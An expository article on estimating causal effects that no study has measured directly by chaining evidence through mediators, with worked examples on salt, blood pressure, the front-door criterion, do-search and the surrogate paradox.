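# Estimating causal effects never directly studied by chaining evidence through mediators

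## What it means to chain causal evidence

Researchers often want to know how X affects Y when nobody has studied the two together. They may still have results showing how much X changes an intermediate variable M, and how much M changes Y. Combining these results gives a *chained estimate* of X's effect on Y. Physicians, regulators and policy analysts have long reasoned this way, and AI research systems that combine published papers now do so too. The conclusion is sometimes sound, but it can be false even when both results are true.

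*Salt warning labels in the out-of-home food sector* (Evans, Brealey and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of menu labels in a Liverpool pub in the summer of 2024. Some tables got the ordinary lunch menu, and others got one with a red triangle under each of the five dishes, out of sixteen, that contained more than 3 g of salt. Across 454 diners, those with the labelled menu ordered 0.54 g less salt on average and ate 0.46 g less. The reduction in salt eaten is uncertain, because it shrank to 0.31 g and lost statistical significance in a model that allowed for diners' characteristics and for people at the same table ordering alike. A note at the foot of the labelled menu warned that salt can raise blood pressure, but the researchers did not measure diners' blood pressure.

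Other people have studied salt and blood pressure at length. *Effect of dose and duration of reduction in dietary sodium* (Huang, Trieu and colleagues, 2020) pooled 133 randomised trials with 12,197 participants. Systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) fell by 1.10 mmHg for each 50 mmol cut in daily sodium, which is about 2.9 g of salt.

X is the warning label, M is the salt a person eats and Y is blood pressure. The effect of X on M is the *first link*, and the effect of M on Y is the *second link*. If each gram of salt has the same effect on blood pressure, the chained estimate is the product of the two links. The 0.46 g of salt contains about 8 mmol of sodium. At 1.10 mmHg per 50 mmol, the estimate is 8 × 1.10/50, or roughly 0.17 mmHg, for someone who eats such a lunch every day and changes nothing else. Trials that lasted longer than two weeks gave a steeper rate, 2.13 mmHg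 per 50 mmol, which roughly doubles the estimate but still leaves it small.

The effect's small size is one reason it hasn't been studied directly. Suppose systolic readings vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 mmHg would need roughly 120,000 people in each group, all eating from their assigned menu for weeks. Even modest trials of menu labels are hard to run in real canteens and restaurants. *The impact of the English calorie labelling policy on the energy content* describes this difficulty with calorie labels, where many trials have been short and have covered only a few sites.

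Delay is worse when Y is a disease. According to *Sodium Intake and Health*, by 2021 researchers had run no randomised trial designed to compare low with moderate sodium intake on clinical outcomes. Other designs would be unethical, such as assigning people to eat very salty food for decades to see who has a stroke. Sometimes nobody has thought of the study, because the people who test menus and the people who treat hypertension work in different departments.

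Sometimes, too, the study exists and the person building the chain has missed it. For example, *Impact of an Innovative Equipment to Monitor and Control Salt Usage* (Silva-Santos, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a kitchen device that tested how controlling salt in home cooking affects blood pressure.

### Causes, links and diagrams

Here, X causes Y if setting X to one value rather than another would change Y. The notation do(X) means that someone has set X rather than merely observed it. *Do-search* (Karvanen, Tikka and Hyttinen, 2020) defines the causal effect of X on Y as P(Y | do(X)), the distribution of Y when an intervention forces X to a given value. In the pub, the researchers perform do(X) by handing a table the labelled menu. The *average effect* is the difference in the mean of Y between two settings of X. The 0.46 g is an average effect of the label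 on salt eaten, so some diners may have eaten more.

Two studies of salt shakers in English fish and chip shops illustrate the difference between setting a variable and observing it. Some shops use shakers with 5 holes instead of the standard 17. In *Reducing the Salt Added to Takeaway Food*, Goffe, Wrieden and colleagues (2016) had volunteers shake both kinds in a laboratory. The 5-hole shaker delivered about a third as much salt, which is a result about do(X) because the researchers set the shaker type. In a companion survey, *Comparison of sodium content of meals served by independent takeaways*, Goffe, Hillier-Brown and colleagues (2016) bought a meal from each of 61 shops and noted which shaker the server used. Meals from the 5-hole shops had less sodium per 100 g (142.5 mg against 182.0 mg). Adjusting for meal price and area reduced the estimated gap from 37 to 28 mg, and it was no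 longer statistically significant.

The researchers suspected that more expensive shops have richer customers, and that these shops both favour the 5-hole shaker and salt more lightly whichever shaker they use. Affluence would then be a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables associated even if neither affects the other. This remains a suspicion, since meal prices did not differ detectably between the two groups of shops. Menus would pose the same problem if restaurants chose whether to print warnings, because a health-minded owner might both print them and tell the cook to use less salt. Evans and colleagues avoided this by assigning menus at random.

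Salt eaten is the *mediator* (M) in the menu case, a variable that X changes and that in turn changes Y. A *direct effect* is any part of X's effect on Y that does not pass through M. For example, the red triangle might move a diner from a pie to a salad with more potassium, which lowers blood pressure by another route. Whether an effect is direct depends on the chosen mediator. *Measuring Sodium from Discretionary Salt* describes a trial in Chinese care homes where kitchens switched to a potassium-enriched salt substitute. Residents' blood pressure fell although the sodium in their urine did not change, so with sodium as M, the whole measured effect was direct. Despite the similar name, *direct evidence* means a study that changes or compares X and measures Y, and the menu case has no such study.

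An *effect modifier* is a characteristic on which the size or sign of an effect depends. Huang and colleagues found several effect modifiers for the second link. The same cut in sodium lowered systolic pressure more in older people, in non-white populations and in people whose pressure was already high.

A *causal diagram* puts these assumptions on paper. For the menu it reads

label → salt eaten → blood pressure

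and the arrows that are absent matter more than the two that are present. With no arrow running straight from label to blood pressure, the diagram asserts that there is no direct effect. A two-headed arrow between two variables stands for a confounder that nobody has observed, so leaving it out asserts that there is none. The researcher has to supply the diagram from knowledge of the subject.

An effect is *identifiable* if a causal diagram and the available data together determine it uniquely. To prove that an effect is not identifiable, Karvanen and colleagues construct two models that agree on all the available data but disagree about the effect. For example, the only data might be a survey of restaurants that chose whether to print warnings. In one model, the labels cut salt, while in the other they do nothing and health-minded owners account for the entire difference. If both models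 would produce the same survey, surveying another million diners would not show which is correct. Identifiability is therefore separate from precision, and a narrow confidence interval is not evidence of it.

### Three tasks that look alike

Predicting an effect that nobody has studied differs from *mediation analysis*, though the two are easily confused. Mediation analysis starts from an effect that has been studied and tries to explain how it comes about. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) describes the aim as quantifying the part of an effect that passes through intermediate variables. For example, the total effect of salt substitutes on blood pressure is well established. *Blood Pressure Reduction Effects of Salt Substitutes in Different Application Settings* reports a 4.7 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure across 21 randomised trials. Mediation analysis could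 help answer the open question of how much of this reduction comes from less sodium and how much from more potassium.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The contribution of sodium reduction and potassium increase*, studied that question in a very large trial in rural China, where the substitute had lowered systolic pressure by 3.3 mmHg. They multiplied the observed changes in sodium and potassium by estimates, drawn from several datasets, of how much blood pressure changes per unit of each, and attributed between 12% and 39% of the fall to sodium. A chained estimate uses the same multiplication, which is why the two tasks get confused, but here the trial had measured the total effect, so the result could be compared with it. Chaining through sodium alone, using the rate from trials of sodium reduction, would have predicted a fall of about 0.7 mmHg, and without the trial there would have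 been no way to know how much of the effect was missing.

*Network meta-analysis* also estimates a comparison that nobody has made, by comparing two treatments through a comparator that they share. *Comparative Effectiveness of Behavioural Sodium-Reduction Interventions for Intensive Systolic Blood Pressure Control* (Prommas, Uchibori and colleagues, 2026) pooled 46 trials in people with raised blood pressure. Compared with no intervention, salt substitutes lowered systolic pressure by 6.78 mmHg and conventional health education lowered it by 1.43 mmHg. The difference between these effects gives substitutes a 5.35 mmHg advantage over education, without the need for a trial that compares them directly. But every trial in such a network gave people a treatment and then measured Y, so only a particular pairing of treatments is missing. In the menu case, no one has measured Y after changing X,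 and the sections to come deal only with this task.

### What data there may be

Chains also differ in what supports each link. The table sets out the situations that recur later.

| Situation | First link | Second link | Salt example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, M and Y measured together | One study records all three variables in the same people | The same study | A survey that asks about adding salt, estimates salt intake and takes blood pressure |
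| Two separate experiments | Experimenters set X and measure M | Other experimenters set M and measure Y | The menu trial of Evans and colleagues, joined to the sodium trials |
| A survey and an experiment | Either one | The other | Habits of adding salt from a survey, joined to the sodium trials |
| Associations for one or both links | Researchers compare people or places as they find them | The same, or an experiment | The survey of chip shops, joined to a survey of salt intake and blood pressure |

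The rows overlap because a survey gives only an association until some argument justifies reading it as an effect. The first row is not strictly a chain, since the same people supply data on both X and Y. It is included because the front-door formula can use M to estimate the effect of X on Y even when a hidden confounder biases the direct comparison between them.

Karvanen and colleagues worked through an example of the third row. Their X was the habit of adding salt in the kitchen and at the table, which they scored from 0 to 6 using three questions in a large American health survey. Among 9,957 people, those with the top score took in about 1.2 g more salt a day than those with a score of zero, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. For the second link, they used a meta-analysis of 34 randomised trials. They estimated that if everyone in the United States stopped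 adding salt, mean systolic pressure would fall by 1.2 mmHg, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 0.5. They think errors in people's recall of what they had eaten may partly explain the wide interval.

Real collections of studies are often messier than the table. *Causally Interpretable Meta-Mediation Analysis With Missing At Random Mediator and Outcome Data* (2026) covers a set in which some studies record all three variables and others record only the first link. In genetics, one group of studies measures how active a gene is and another records who has a disease, so no one person has both measurements. *Semiparametric Mediation Analysis with Separately Observed Mediator and Outcome under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) takes this as its central case and notes that confounding between M and Y is then especially hard to handle, because M and Y are never observed together.

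Karvanen and colleagues found that the rows cannot, in general, be ranked with experiments at the top. Under some diagrams two experiments identify the effect and a survey does not, while under others only the survey does.

### Four questions to ask of any chain

Whether a chained estimate deserves belief comes down to four questions, and the menu case raises all of them.

1. **Does M carry the whole effect?** The product of 0.17 mmHg counts only what the label does through salt. Evans and colleagues found no significant change in the other macronutrients that diners ate, but potassium is a mineral and falls outside that check.

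2. **Is each link causal?** Both links in the menu case come from randomised trials. Had the first come from the chip shops, it might have reflected who the customers were.

3. **Do the same people show both links?** Labels might work mainly on diners whose blood pressure barely responds to salt. In the pub, the effect on salt ordered did not vary detectably with age or education. Starting blood pressure modifies the second link, and nobody there had measured it.

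4. **Do the links hold in the population of interest?** To *transport* an effect is to carry it from the population in which someone estimated it over to another. The diners in Liverpool had a median age of 52, and each received £25 for taking part. The participants in the sodium trials cut their intake by 130 mmol a day on average, some sixteen times the change at the pub, and more than half of the results came from interventions of two weeks or less. Even the laboratory result on shakers may not survive the move to a shop, since servers who get less salt from each shake may simply shake for longer.

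## When the effect can be calculated from separate studies

Suppose M carries the whole effect of X on Y. One experiment has set X and measured M, and another, in the same population, has set M and measured Y. If no hidden common cause affects both M and Y, the result of the missing study follows by arithmetic:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σₘ P(M = m | do(X)) × P(Y | do(M = m))

Σₘ means a sum over every value m of the mediator M. For each m, the formula multiplies the probability that setting X produces m by the probability of Y when someone sets M to m.

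In this example, X, M and Y are each either 0 or 1. Switching X from 0 to 1 raises P(M = 1) from 0.3 to 0.7, and switching M from 0 to 1 raises P(Y = 1) from 0.2 to 0.6. With X at 0, P(Y = 1) is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. With X at 1, it is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. So X raises P(Y = 1) by 0.16, which is 0.4 × 0.4, the product of the two separate effects.

Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, proved that the overall effect in a chain of binary variables is the product of the effects at each step, provided that each variable affects later ones only through the chain and nothing confounds any step. The effects multiply because the probability of the outcome, P(Y = 1), rises in a straight line with the probability of the mediator, P(M = 1), for example from 0.2 when nobody has M to 0.6 when everybody does. The theorem covers chains of any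 length, but the overall effect shrinks quickly as links are added. Five links with effects of 0.4 each give an overall effect of about 0.01.

When M has more than two values, multiplying average effects is safe only if Y responds to M in a straight line. If Y responds only once M passes a threshold, an X that changes M only below that threshold will change the average of M but have no effect on Y. The full formula handles this case because it uses the whole distribution of M, but a published trial may give only the mean change. The menu calculation therefore had to assume that each gram of salt has the same effect.

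The product is also an average over a population, and researchers can learn little from it about any one person. Dawid and colleagues imagine a medicine that raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. If Ann took it and is healthy, the probability that the medicine is the reason could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Even if researchers watched her pass through arbitrarily many intermediate steps, all alike and all in the right direction, the lower limit might rise only to 0.58.

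### The front-door criterion

Sometimes the only data come from a survey that recorded X, M and Y in the same people, and a hidden cause of both X and Y biases the direct comparison. Pearl (1995) showed in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* that the effect can still be estimated using the mediator. In his example, X is smoking, M is tar in the lungs, Y is lung cancer, and the hidden cause is a genotype that causes both nicotine cravings and cancer.

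His conditions use the idea of a *back-door path*, a route between two variables that begins with an arrow pointing into the first of them. Such a route can create an association that is not an effect. A variable *blocks* the route if comparing only people who share its value removes that association. M satisfies the *front-door criterion* if:

1. M lies on every directed path from X to Y, so smoking causes cancer only through tar.
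2. There is no open back-door path from X to M, so smoking and tar have no common cause.
3. X blocks every back-door path from M to Y, so the genotype is related to tar only through smoking.

The effect is then

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) × Σₓ′ P(Y | x′, m) P(x′)

where x′ runs over all the values of X. Every term on the right comes from the survey. Javidian and Valtorta (2018), in *A Proof of the Front-Door Adjustment Formula*, prove it in three steps, which in the smoking example go as follows.

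**The effect of smoking on tar.** Nothing confounds smoking and tar, so the effect can be read directly from the survey: P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).

Smokers have more tar in their lungs and more often carry the genotype, so simply comparing cancer rates in people with and without tar would give a biased estimate of tar's effect. Making the comparison separately among smokers and non-smokers removes this bias. Averaging the cancer rates at tar level m across the two groups gives P(Y | do(m)) = Σₓ′ P(Y | x′, m) P(x′). Each group is weighted by its share of the population, because changing the tar in someone's lungs would not change whether they smoke.

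By the rules of probability, P(Y | do(x)) is the sum over m of P(m | do(x)) × P(Y | do(x), m). Once someone has set X, the genotype no longer influences who smokes, so nothing confounds tar and cancer, and the probability of cancer is the same whether tar is observed at m or set to m. With tar held at m, smoking makes no further difference to cancer. P(Y | do(x), m) therefore equals P(Y | do(m)), and substituting the two links gives the formula.

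The front-door formula is thus the two-experiment formula with a calculation from the survey in place of each experiment.

Some invented numbers show it at work. Half the population smokes and half carries the genotype, but carriers make up 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. Tar occurs in 70% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. The survey finds these rates of cancer:

| | With tar | Without tar |
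|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Non-smokers | 0.54 | 0.14 |

Overall, 54% of smokers and 26% of non-smokers get cancer, a gap of 0.28. The front-door formula first averages each column, which gives 0.60 with tar and 0.20 without. Weighting these averages by how common tar is in each group gives 0.48 under do(smoking) and 0.32 under do(not smoking). The effect of smoking is the difference, 0.16, and the genotype accounts for the other 0.12 of the gap.

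The formula can remove the influence of a genotype that nobody measured. *Reconciliation of back-door and front-door adjustments* (2024) shows by algebra that it gives the same result as measuring the hidden cause and adjusting for it. Carriers are more common among smokers than in the whole population, and less common among non-smokers. Averaging the two groups in proportion to their population shares brings the share of carriers back to 50%, as in the whole population.

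Javidian and Valtorta require every combination of X and M to occur. If every smoker had tar and no non-smoker did, there would be no smokers without tar to compare with those who have it, and the formula could not separate the effect of tar from that of the genotype.

The criterion is also stricter than necessary. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) gives a diagram in which a set of variables fails the conditions but the formula is still correct, and *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) offers a looser set of conditions. A mediator that fails the criterion may therefore still be usable, but checking this requires a more general method.

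### Which studies are enough

Karvanen and colleagues asked which collections of studies identify the effect of adding salt (X) on blood pressure (Y) through salt intake (M). They checked nine collections under each of seven causal diagrams. In every diagram, X affects Y only through M. The diagrams differ in which pairs of variables have a hidden common cause, and the column headings below list these pairs. In the last two columns, a measured characteristic W, such as age, also affects X, M and Y. An "experiment on X" sets X and measures M, an "experiment on M" sets M and measures Y, and "by W" means the study reports results separately for each value of W.

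| Data available | X–Y | X–M | X–Y, X–M | M–Y | M–Y, X–Y | X–Y, plus W | X–Y, X–M, plus W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of X, M and Y | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Survey of X and M; experiment on M | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Experiment on X; experiment on M | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Survey of M and Y; experiment on X | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
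| Separate surveys of each pair; experiment on X | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Survey of X, M, Y and W | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Survey of X, M and W; experiment on M, by W | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Both experiments, by W | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Both experiments, by W; distribution of W | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Only 22 of the 63 answers are yes. When hidden causes link both M with Y and X with Y, none of the options in the table is enough to calculate the effect. The only remedy is to set X and measure Y directly, in the experiment the chain was meant to replace.

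**Two experiments can estimate an effect that a survey would get wrong.** Suppose people who like salty food both use the shaker and buy saltier ready meals. Their taste is a hidden cause of both X and M, so an estimate from a survey would count salt from the meals as salt from the shaker. Randomly assigning who uses the shaker removes the connection between taste and shaker use.

**A survey can also identify an effect that two experiments cannot.** Suppose an inherited trait affects both salt intake and blood pressure, but nothing confounds the habit of adding salt. People with different habits are then comparable, so P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X), which the survey measures directly. The two experiments lack this direct evidence, and they fail because the trait may affect both how strongly a person's intake responds to the habit and how strongly their blood pressure responds to intake. Each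 experiment averages over the trait separately, so neither shows whether the people with the strong first response also have the strong second one. In the extreme case, X can determine Y completely while both experiments show no effect.

The product of the links is still correct if the trait only adds a fixed amount to everyone's intake and pressure and does not change the responses. The table does not rely on such an assumption about the form of the effects. Karvanen and colleagues warn that when an effect can be identified only with an assumption like this, the estimate may be very sensitive to it.

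**The distribution of a covariate can decide the matter.** Suppose that both links are 0.6 in older people and 0.2 in younger people, and that half the population is old. Each experiment, averaged over everybody, reports a link of 0.4, and the chain predicts 0.16. The true effect is 0.36 in the old and 0.04 in the young, which averages 0.20. Experiments that report results by age repair this, but only for someone who also knows how many people are old. If the old were a tenth of the population, the same results would imply an effect of 0.07. The formula weights by P(w) for this reason:

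P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(w) × P(m | do(X), w) × P(Y | do(m), w), summing over m and w

**Associations between pairs of variables can't always replace one survey of all three.** In the smoking example, a survey of tar and cancer alone would show a gap of 0.45, although the effect of tar is 0.40, because people with tar are more often smokers and so more often carriers. Correcting this requires the cancer rate for each combination of smoking and tar, which separate surveys of each pair do not provide, however large they are. This is a problem when working from published papers, which often report one pair at a time.

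Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*, proved that if observational data on every measured variable in the diagram cannot identify the effect of X on Y, adding experiments only on variables that lie between X and Y cannot make it identifiable. A trial of M is therefore not always worth adding, though it can replace a survey that nobody has done, as in the table's X–Y column.

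An experiment on X sometimes can, even if it measured only M. Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability*, work through a case in which a survey of X, M and Y is not enough but an earlier experiment recorded how X changes M. The effect is then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σₘ P(m | do(X)) × P(Y | X, m)

with the second term from the survey. This works if hidden causes link X with M but neither of them with Y. It even tolerates a direct effect, because P(Y | X, m) already includes whatever X does to Y at a given level of M.

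### How do-search finds a formula

Karvanen and colleagues filled in the table with *do-search*, a program that takes a causal diagram, a list of the available distributions and the effect wanted. *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2019) describes how it works. The program combines ordinary probability with *do-calculus*, Pearl's three rules for when the diagram allows ignoring an observation, treating an intervention as an observation, or ignoring an intervention. It applies every permitted step to the distributions it has, adds the results to them and repeats until it derives the wanted effect or finds nothing new.

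For the two experiments, a successful derivation runs like this:

1. Start from P(Y | do(M)). X affects Y only through M, so also setting X changes nothing: P(Y | do(M)) = P(Y | do(X), do(M)).
2. Once X is set, nothing confounds M and Y, so observing M is as good as setting it: P(Y | do(X), do(M)) = P(Y | do(X), M).
3. Multiply by P(M | do(X)), which the other experiment supplies, to get P(M, Y | do(X)).
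4. Sum over M to get P(Y | do(X)).

If the diagram contains a hidden common cause of M and Y, the second step is no longer legitimate and this derivation stops there.

The method also handles cases that few people would work out by hand. In an example from Tikka and colleagues, a company wants to know how employees' performance affects their salaries, partly through a bonus. Its registry holds salary, bonus, education and performance. Attitude to work affects both performance and the bonus, but it appears only in an anonymous survey that the company cannot match to the registry. The program finds a formula that uses both sources without linking individual records. It can also handle some kinds of missing data, for instance when researchers measured salt intake mostly in people with unusually high or low blood pressure.

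Do-search is *sound*, meaning that any formula it returns is correct for the diagram it was given. For data from several sources, nobody has proved that it is *complete*, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists. A formula may still exist when do-search finds none, so Karvanen and colleagues proved every "no" in the table separately, each with a pair of conflicting models.

Complete algorithms exist for narrower problems. Tikka and colleagues list one by Lee, Correa and Bareinboim (2019) that takes any collection of experiments, whichever variables they set. But each experiment must have measured all the other variables in the diagram, which is rare in chained evidence. The menu trial, for example, did not measure blood pressure.

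Running time is another limit because it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers can often reduce it by grouping variables that play the same role.

### The diagram is an input

Do-search works out what follows if its diagram is right, but it cannot check the diagram. Given the two experiments in the table and a diagram with hidden causes shared by X and M and by X and Y, the program returns the chain formula. If the diagram also has a hidden cause shared by M and Y, the program returns nothing. The two trial reports are the same in both cases and do not show which diagram is correct.

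Pearl says the basic limitation of his methods is that the results rest on causal assumptions that observational studies usually cannot test. He also shows that adding an arrow to a diagram can prevent an effect from being identified but can never help identify it, unless one assumes something about the form of the effects. This gives a researcher who wants an answer, or a program rewarded for giving one, a reason to leave arrows out, so each omission needs its own evidence.

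Researchers can partly test these assumptions. Dawid and colleagues note that if the chain is complete and unconfounded, X carries no further information about Y once M is known. If people with the same M but different X have different rates of Y, at least one assumption is false. Passing the test does not prove the assumptions, and the test requires data on X, M and Y from the same people, so someone with only two separate trials cannot run it.

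### The salt estimate in full

Karvanen and colleagues used do-search when estimating what would happen if Americans stopped adding salt. In their diagram, age, sex, ethnicity and hypertension may affect the habit of adding salt, salt intake and blood pressure. Education and eating out may affect the habit and intake, and a hidden cause may affect both the habit and blood pressure. The diagram has no hidden cause shared by intake and blood pressure. It also has none shared by the habit and intake, so it excludes the taste for salty food described above.

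With that diagram, do-search returns a formula with three ingredients:

- **The population.** The survey gives the mix of background characteristics among Americans.
- **The first link.** A regression on the survey data predicts sodium intake from the habit score and the background characteristics. Each point on the score goes with 77 mg more sodium a day (95% interval 58 to 97). Going from the top score of 6 to 0 removes 0.46 g, or about 20 mmol.
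- **The second link.** A regression across the 34 trials relates the change in systolic pressure to the change in sodium. The slope is 0.046 mmHg per mmol in people with normal pressure and 0.069 in people with hypertension.

Joining the two links gives the average fall of 1.2 mmHg mentioned earlier, whose 95% interval includes zero. For people with hypertension and the top habit score, the estimate is a fall of 3.0 mmHg (0.9 to 6.2). The researchers obtained the intervals by resampling both data sources together, so they include the statistical uncertainty in both links but not any uncertainty about the diagram.

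The estimates look too large given the links they were calculated from. For someone with hypertension and the top score, a 20 mmol change in sodium at 0.069 mmHg per mmol gives 1.4 mmHg, less than half of the reported 3.0. The rest seems to come from the terms for age, sex and ethnicity in the trial regression. The regression adds these terms to the predicted change instead of multiplying them by the change in sodium, so it can predict a fall in pressure for a person whose sodium intake stays the same. This made little difference in the trials, where sodium changed a lot, but it matters for a change this small. Even if every American had the top score, the product of the links would be between 0.9 and 1.4 mmHg, and many have lower scores. Uncertainty in the extra terms may also explain part of the wide interval. The problem is in the statistical model that the researchers fitted to one term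 of the formula, not in the formula that do-search returned.

The estimate also depends on the researchers' assumption that two measurements of sodium correspond to each other. The trials measured sodium in urine, while the survey asked people what they had eaten on two days and calculated sodium from their answers. The researchers need this assumption to treat M as the same variable in both links. But people may misremember what they ate, and calculating sodium from a list of foods can easily miss salt added at the table. Do-search can't detect such errors, because it treats two measurements as the same variable if the researcher gives them the same letter.

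### When nobody has measured M and Y together

Surveys of separate pairs of variables can be enough in the front-door setting, but only with further assumptions. In *Integrating Incomplete Data for Mediation Analysis*, Derkach, Sampson and Pfeiffer studied whether the number of milk-producing structures in the breast (M) mediates the effect of a genetic risk score (X) on breast cancer (Y). They had measured X and M in one group of women. For X and Y, and for M and Y, they had only other researchers' published odds ratios.

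They assume that X and M each contribute a fixed amount to the risk of cancer on a suitable scale, such as log odds, and that the contributions add together. If all three sources also describe the same population, with the same background characteristics recorded, the pairwise results determine how Y depends on X and M together, provided X and M are not perfectly correlated. The method can allow the effect of M to vary with X only if someone has reported that effect separately for each level of X.

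In Derkach's problem, some study had measured M and Y in the same people. Li and Wang's *Semiparametric Mediation Analysis with Separately Observed Mediator and Outcome under Unmeasured Confounding* doesn't require such a study. It uses one source with X and Y and another with X and M. Since X and Y are measured together, this is mediation analysis and not a chained estimate. But it is still relevant here, because the method has to recover the second link without data on M and Y from the same people.

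The effect can be calculated using *instruments*, variables that shift M and affect Y only through M. Both sources must record them. Suppose a genetic variant raises M by two units in one source and raises Y by one unit in the other. If the relationship between M and Y is linear, each unit of M must raise Y by half a unit, even though no one has had both M and Y measured. Li and Wang do not assume linearity. They weight people by their instrument values so that the distribution of M among people with X matches the distribution that would occur without X, and then see how Y changes. This requires any variation in M to show up in the instruments.

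Three other assumptions carry most of the weight:

- Nothing confounds X or the instruments with M or Y, after adjustment for the recorded background characteristics.
- Hidden causes may affect both M and Y, but they must not alter the size of M's effect on Y.
- People with the same X, instruments and background have the same joint distribution of M, Y and hidden causes in both sources. The researchers call this *latent alignment*.

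Alignment allows the two sources to differ in, say, average age, as long as people of the same age behave alike in both. Alignment cannot be fully checked with these data, because it concerns M and Y together.

Li and Wang tried the method on a genetic variant associated with dementia. They had diagnoses for 328 people from the first phase of a long-running study and gene activity for 352 people from later phases. They estimated that the variant lowered the risk of dementia within seven years by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 15-point fall to a 2-point rise. Much of this effect seemed to pass through the gene *PTK2B* and almost none through *CD33*. All the intervals included zero, and Li and Wang call the results suggestive, which is the most the method can offer with a few hundred people in each source.

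### Learning from experiments without a diagram

Pearl also considered the reverse case, where the feasible experiment comes before X in the causal order. Researchers can't set a person's cholesterol directly, but they can assign diets. They can use such a *surrogate experiment* to calculate the effect of cholesterol on heart disease if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and nothing confounds cholesterol and heart disease, or if they can measure a suitable variable between those two. Bareinboim and Pearl later worked out exactly when experiments on other variables are enough to calculate the effect of X, given complete observational data and a diagram.

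In *CIDER-FM*, Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026) try to learn from surrogate experiments without a causal diagram. They trained a neural network on many artificial causal systems. Given tables of data from a new system, some observational and some from experiments on variables other than X, the network predicts the distribution of Y under do(X). In effect, it averages over the causal systems that could have produced the tables.

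Gao and colleagues distinguish three situations: the observational data may already identify the effect, the experiments may make it identifiable, or it may remain unidentifiable, although the experiments can still rule out some possible answers. With unlimited data, a surrogate experiment can narrow the range of possible answers or leave it unchanged, but cannot widen it.

The benefit of experimental data varies. On 560 artificial systems with linear relationships, the mean squared error was 95 with experimental data, compared with 472 for a version of the network given the same number of observational samples. On systems with more complicated relationships, the errors were 289 and 299, too close to distinguish. On a real optical apparatus, the task was to predict how the setting of a red light changes a light sensor's reading. The gain was just as slight there, with errors of 6,810 and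 6,861.

The network still depends on causal assumptions, even though it doesn't need a diagram. The assumptions are built into the choice of artificial systems used for training, where they are harder to see than arrows in a diagram. The tests covered systems of at most ten variables and assumed that all the data came from one population. Each table also had to contain the same variables, so the network as built cannot combine a trial that measured only M with a trial that measured only Y.

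## How two true links can give a false conclusion

X can raise M, and M can raise Y, while X lowers Y. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the *surrogate paradox*. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. All three effects are averages over the same population, so the paradox can occur without small samples or differences between countries. Chen and colleagues showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets several criteria statisticians had already proposed, including the strict one that X affects Y only through M.

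VanderWeele (2013) described three ways that two true links can give a false conclusion. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, restate them as questions to ask about a surrogate M: whether X might have a harmful direct effect on Y, whether a confounder might explain the association between M and Y, and whether the people in whom X changes M might differ from those in whom M changes Y.

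### An opposing direct effect

Warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, prevents strokes in people with a common heart-rhythm disorder, and avoiding a stroke prolongs life. But warfarin can also cause dangerous bleeding. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) uses the drug as an example of a treatment that improves the surrogate and still kills some patients.

Suppose a drug prevents 20 strokes in every 1,000 patients, and half of those strokes would have been fatal. Chaining these two links predicts 10 fewer deaths. But if the drug also causes 15 fatal bleeds in the same 1,000 patients, the net result is 5 more deaths. The prediction is wrong even though both links are correct, because neither link includes the bleeds.

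The previous section described a partial test for this problem, which checks that X makes no difference to Y among people with the same M. Ma and colleagues construct a population that passes this test although X has large direct effects. Half of the people with the low value of M do well, as do three quarters of those with the high value, with or without X. Yet X harms 23.5% of the population. All of that harm must be direct, because X doesn't worsen M for anyone and M doesn't worsen Y for anyone. The test doesn't detect this harm because X also helps other people with the same M, and the harms and benefits cancel out.

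### A confounded second link

Suppose that half of a population is health-conscious, and that 80% of this half have a high level of some vitamin in their blood, compared with 20% of everyone else. Their ten-year survival is as follows:

| | Low vitamin level | High vitamin level |
|---|---|---|
| Health-conscious people | 90% | 88% |
| Everyone else | 70% | 68% |

The vitamin slightly harms both groups. But most people with a high level are health-conscious, so a survey that doesn't adjust for this shows survival of 84% at the high level and 74% at the low level. Now suppose that a supplement raises the share of people with a high level from 50% to 100%. The chained estimate is a gain of 5 percentage points in survival, but survival actually falls from 79% to 78%.

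This section includes this case because many published second links are associations, which readers can easily mistake for effects. It is not strictly the paradox that Chen and colleagues defined, in which M does raise Y.

### Different people show the two links

The third route is harder to notice because it can defeat two well-run experiments. Suppose that M carries the whole effect of X, and that the population consists of two equal halves:

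| | Effect of X on M | Effect on Y of one unit of M | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Second half | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | −1 |

An experiment on X finds that it raises M by 1 on average. An experiment on M finds that each unit of M raises Y by 1 on average. The chained estimate of X's effect on Y is +1, but the true average effect is −1 because X raises M only in people for whom M lowers Y.

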